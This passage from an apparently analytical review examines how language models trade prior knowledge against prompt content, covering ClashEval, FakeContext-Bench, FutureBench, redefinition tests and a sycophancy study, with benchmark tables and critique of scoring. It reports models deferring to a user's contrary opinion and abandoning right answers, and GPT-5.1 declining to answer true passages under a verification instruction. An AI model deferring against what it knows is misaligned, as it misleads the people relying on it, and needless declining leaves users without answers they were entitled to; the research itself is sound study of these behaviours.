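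Neutral labels may change how fast the model learns as well as where it starts. To check this, one can plot the log odds for natural and neutral labels. The two curves should be parallel if only the prior differs. Ma and colleagues made a similar check and, in four of their five models, detected no difference in the effect of each contrary example with and without names.

The researcher could reduce the extra work by keeping the neutral labels and adding a key to the prompt, such as "K means surprise". Prompts with and without the key would contain identical demonstrations, as in the experiments on stated priors, but the key would call on a belief that the model learned in training. The gap between the curves for these two prompts would measure how much the model gains from knowing what the labels mean. The gap between the keyed and natural prompts would show how much accuracy the model loses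 by having to translate symbols. The key would still bring in both the meaning of "surprise" and the model's expectations about when people use the word, so this design could not give a separate count for the belief about the annotators.

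## Benchmarks that set the prompt against what the model knows

Estimating a prior's strength from learning curves takes prompts of many lengths, but most benchmarks use only two prompts per question. The first contains the question alone, and the second adds a document, a definition or a set of examples that points to a different answer. Researchers then count how often the model gives each answer. The prior in these tests is usually a remembered fact, so a model that keeps to it may well be right.

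### Altered documents

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models, all now several generations old, 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. The models answered first without help and then with a document that contained the answer, sometimes altered. To alter answers, the researchers multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names slightly or absurdly (Bob Green might become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface).

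The table covers questions on which either the model's own answer or the document's was right, but not both.

| Model | Own answer right: kept it | Own answer right: adopted the document's | Document right: adopted its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
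| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

The models usually accepted a correction, but most of them also gave up right answers more often than they kept them. Wu and colleagues define their summary measure, context bias, as the chance of a wrong answer when the document is wrong and the model's own answer is right. Yet the published values, such as 30.4% for GPT-4o, are half the adoption rates in the table. They were apparently calculated over a mix of cases in which the document is right half the time. Under the stated definition, the 15.7% published for Claude Opus would mean that it adopted wrong answers half as often as it actually did.

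The more confident a model was in its unaided answer, measured by average token probability, the less often it adopted the document's answer, though the relationship was not very strong. The slope of adoption against confidence ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 depending on the subject. At the steepest, adoption fell by 18 percentage points as confidence rose from 50% to 90%. One rule kept the unaided answer whenever its confidence ranked higher than that of the answer given with the document. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, so the probabilities held useful information that the model's answers did not reflect. The rule also made the model keep more of its own mistakes.

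Implausible documents were less persuasive. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg and GPT-4o's unaided answer was 20. It still answered 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300, but it adopted the document's value when that was 30 or 45. Testing several values shows which alternatives the model treated as plausible, which a single answer cannot show. The measure of implausibility is reliable only if the recorded answers are correct, and another of the paper's examples gives about 49 seconds as the Olympic record for skating 10,000 metres, which would require a speed of about 730 kilometres an hour.

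Other text in the prompt also mattered. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 38% of the time, down from 58%. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024) reports that models were highly receptive to coherent evidence against their own view, but favoured that view when the prompt also contained support for it.

### False theories with worked examples

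FakeContext-Bench, from September 2026, is closer to the flipped-label experiments because its prompts contain demonstrations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote its 3,500 questions for *When Context Misleads*, basing them on 700 false theories in seven subjects. In one prompt, a user claims that every moving object has a "motion force" equal to its mass times its final velocity, divided by time, and works out three examples with this formula. The prompt then asks for the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The actual force depends on the change in velocity, so the correct answer is 4 × 6/3, or 8 newtons. The user's formula gives 4 × 18/3, or 24.

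A program scores the response as "Reality" if it gives the real answer, "Context" if it gives the false theory's answer and "Other" if it gives neither. When both answers appear, the program looks for the one the response gives as its final answer.

| Model | Reality | Context | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 7.6% |
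| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 5.2% |

Li and colleagues treat every Context answer as a failure to judge whether the rule applies, which is debatable in the motion-force example. The user defines motion force as the object's "actual average net force" and then asks for exactly that, so a model with the correct physics could still answer 24 by interpreting the question as a request to apply the theory.

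The scoring may also penalize models that explain both answers. In a check of 100 responses that contained both, the program's scores matched human judgement on all 43 whose final answer came from the false theory, but on only 47 of the 54 whose final answer came from the real one.

The published results for these six models don't include answers given without the false theory, so we can't tell how many of the Context answers replaced something the model knew. The researchers removed parts of the prompt for Qwen3 base models. Their main measure was the Reality rate, the share of Reality answers after excluding Other answers. It rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points when they deleted the statement of the theory, 29.8 when they deleted the examples, and 43.8 when they deleted both. The examples had much more influence than the user's assertion. The rate started at about a quarter, so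 it reached only about 70% even with no theory in the prompt. Some of the false theories evidently match mistakes that these models make anyway.

Training a model to learn better from examples can make it more likely to follow false ones. Symbol tuning, which had helped earlier models follow flipped labels, cut the Reality rate of Qwen3 14B from 24.1% to 8.3%, though it barely changed that of Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues then trained models on matched prompts in which the demonstrated rule sometimes applied to the question and sometimes didn't. This raised the 14B model's Reality rate to 36.9% and its score on a test of ordinary in-context learning from 72.3% to 78.4%. Both scores improved, so they can't depend only on a general willingness to follow examples.

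### The same knowledge under different instructions

The prompt's instructions strongly affect how often a model keeps to what it knows. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models the same questions about news events with the same false passages, and changed only the instruction. The baseline instruction mentions that the passage may be wrong and asks for the answer the model believes. "Verify" asks the model to check whether the passage is trustworthy, but also to use it as the primary basis for the answer. "Adversarial-Aware" warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to prioritize its own knowledge.

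A language model labelled each response as the false passage's answer, the correct answer, a refusal or some other error. The table shows how often models gave the false passage's answer to questions about events that predate their training cutoffs. A question counts as known if the model answered it correctly without a passage. The Verify figures are the baseline plus the reported changes.

| Model | Unknown, baseline | Known, baseline | Known, Verify | Known, Adversarial-Aware |
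|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.6% | 63.2% | 79.6% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.8% | 70.0% | 82.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.0% | 74.1% | 89.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.4% | 33.1% | 70.4% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 53.8% | 21.9% | 82.3% | 13.8% |

Knowing the answer lowered adoption by 20 to 43 points under the baseline instruction. But changing only the instruction raised o4-mini's adoption rate on known questions from 13.8% to 82.3%. A benchmark that uses one instruction therefore measures the model's response to that instruction as well as the strength of its prior.

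The increase under Verify seems to come from the priority it gives the passage, not from the checking. On 902 questions about later events, an instruction to prefer the passage, with no request to check it, raised o4-mini's adoption from 82.3% to 97.3%, compared with 95.6% under Verify. The instructions differ in other wording too, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects.

Across all the later events, the six models adopted 72% to 94% of the false answers under the baseline instruction. This is not obviously a fault, since the models could answer at most 10% of these questions unaided and the passages were fluent news reports that gave no reason for suspicion.

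### Redefined words

A prior can affect a model's probabilities even when the model gives the answer that the prompt requires. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this with a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The new definition calls for "forest", while the usual meaning favours "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has weaker associations, such as "class", and keeps everything else the same. If the margin is ln P(forest) − ln P(hospital), then

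interference = margin in the control prompt − margin with "doctor"

For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, the margin was 8.0 nats with "doctor" and averaged 16.6 over six control words. The old meaning therefore reduced the margin for "forest" by 8.6 nats. The odds were still about 3,000 to 1 in favour of "forest", so a benchmark that counted answers would have shown no effect.

Average interference was positive in all 11 model versions, which were older open models with at most nine billion parameters, and ranged from 1.3 to 2.7 nats. To see whether stronger priors interfere more, Wang also measured each model's preference for words like "hospital" with no redefinition in the prompt. After controls for word frequency, model size and other differences, each extra nat of preference was associated with 0.11 nats more interference. The slope was 0.15 to 0.20 for three of the four kinds of redefinition,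 but close to zero for antonyms, such as defining "small" as "big".

If a definition acted like ordinary evidence and added a fixed amount to the log odds, and the control words favoured neither answer, each extra nat of preference would add a full nat of interference. These slopes are lower, so the definition seems to suppress most of the old association rather than just outweigh it. Errors in measuring the preference would also flatten the slope, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

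### Demonstrations that override expectations about images

Demonstrations can override a strong prior if they make clear which of two methods the task requires. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, often answer that a peacock has two legs when the picture has been edited to give it three. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models make this mistake because they can't count the legs or because they rely on what they know about birds. The prompts contained up to 32 other images with correct answers, balanced where possible so that no answer was more common than another. The five tasks covered leg counts, animal colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another.

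The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers added 16 demonstrations.

| Model | Images that fit expectations | Images that contradict them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | −1.6 | +15.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | +2.9 | +27.2 |

Part of this contrast is a ceiling effect, because accuracy on ordinary images was already high. The counting task gives better evidence, because the 32B model gained 32.6 points on animals with the wrong number of legs but lost 7.0 points on normal ones. Demonstrations apparently made it count the legs instead of recalling the usual number, and it sometimes miscounted.

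Wang and colleagues found that demonstrations raised overall scores by 9.7 to 30.3 points for models of around 30 billion parameters from five families. Smaller Qwen3-VL models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the unusual images. Demonstrations didn't reliably help models count 8 to 16 simple shapes, a task with no misleading expectation to overcome, so they seem to help a model select an ability it already has but do little to teach it a new one.

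One example with a three-legged bird is enough to distinguish counting the visible legs from recalling how many legs birds have. Emotion labels follow no such simple rule, so this result doesn't conflict with the weak effect of demonstrations on them.

### Pushback near a model's decision boundary

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* provides the most direct evidence that the strength of a belief predicts how far it moves. It tests the influence of a user's contrary opinion on models' verdicts in 240 short moral scenarios. The researchers asked each model for its verdict 21 times per scenario to measure how close its verdicts were to an even split. They then replayed one of its answers, added a sentence in which the user said they were fairly confident of the opposite verdict, and asked again. In a control, they left that sentence out. The effect is the difference in how often the verdict changed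 with and without the sentence.

Across ten frontier models, the effect was on average 39.7 points larger on scenarios where at least four of the 21 verdicts had differed from the majority than on those where all 21 had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 91.7 points on the ten scenarios where its verdicts had been most divided and 17.5 points on those where they had been unanimous. Claude Opus 5 showed no effect on either kind of scenario.

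A gap of this size can arise even if models give the user's opinion the same weight when they are unsure as when they are confident. If the opinion always adds 2 to the log odds of the opposite verdict, that verdict's probability rises 38 points, from 50% to 88%, when the model is unsure, but only 6 points, from 1% to 7%, when the model is nearly certain. The result is what one would expect if models add new evidence to their starting odds. But a user's opinion also puts social pressure on the model, so demonstrations may not work the same way.

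The average over all scenarios hides this pattern. Sonnet 5's overall effect was 25.5 points, far below its effect on unsettled scenarios. Yet in the three models that moved most, the unanimous scenarios accounted for about half the total effect because there were so many of them. Two models with equal beliefs and equal openness to the user could score differently if they were tested on scenario sets with different shares of hard cases.

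### Following the prompt or resisting it

Benchmarks differ in which outcome they count as good. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 older models, rewards following the prompt. Its questions describe a football shoot-out with altered rules, such as a point for every miss, and the model has to say who won. Reasoning models were right every time and the others about 90% of the time. Scores were lower when the prompt included worked examples, but Albright and colleagues drew the questions for those prompts from the half that models had found hardest, so the examples may not have caused the drop.

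A model that always followed the prompt would do perfectly on Absurd World and score zero for Reality on FakeContext-Bench. Both scoring rules are reasonable, because a prompt can set the rules of a game but can't make a false claim about force true. To do well on both benchmarks, a model must tell whether the prompt is stipulating a rule or asserting a fact, and a prompt like the motion-force one leaves this unclear. ClashEval and FutureBench avoid the problem by including both true and false documents and counting only the true answer as correct. This design also shows how much accuracy a model loses by being too cautious. Under the Verify instruction, GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer.

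Scores for changing an answer under pressure have the same problem. On arithmetic questions in the sycophancy study, the same opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. A plain count of changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's deference.

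CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also rewards following the prompt. Its 1,899 tasks depend on material in the prompt that models are unlikely to have learned, such as the laws of a fictional country. When a model was tested without that material, it solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. Ignoring something in the prompt played a part in 55.3% of GPT-5.1's failures, the lowest share of any model tested, and 66.3% of Doubao 1.6's, the highest. The error categories overlap because a response can ignore one part of the prompt and misapply another.

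A model can ignore part of a prompt without preferring a prior. In one example from Dou and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro planned a drone delivery but left out a required request for airspace clearance. It missed an instruction, and nothing indicates that it relied on a remembered fact instead. To attribute such an error to the prior, a researcher would need to show that the model does the same thing without the document.

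### What an error count leaves out

As with flipped labels, an answer shows only which influence was stronger. Two models' answers can both be counted in the Context column even if one model had a far stronger prior and also learned far more from the examples.

A Context answer can also come from a model that never knew the real answer, or from one that knew it but inferred that the user wanted something else. A Reality answer is ambiguous too, since a model that failed to work out the demonstrated rule has no other answer to give. Li and colleagues assume that their models know the textbook answer. FutureBench checks this with a single unaided response, which can't distinguish a lucky guess from near certainty.

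Researchers could remove much of this ambiguity with the existing questions. They could record the probability of the unaided answer for each question, as ClashEval does, and then vary the number of false examples from none to dozens. They could also add a second version of each prompt that says the user wants the theory applied. If a model gave 24 newtons in that version and 8 in the original, it had learned the rule but did not apply it without being told to. If it gave 24 in both, researchers could repeat the original with fewer examples to find how many it takes to displace the real answer.
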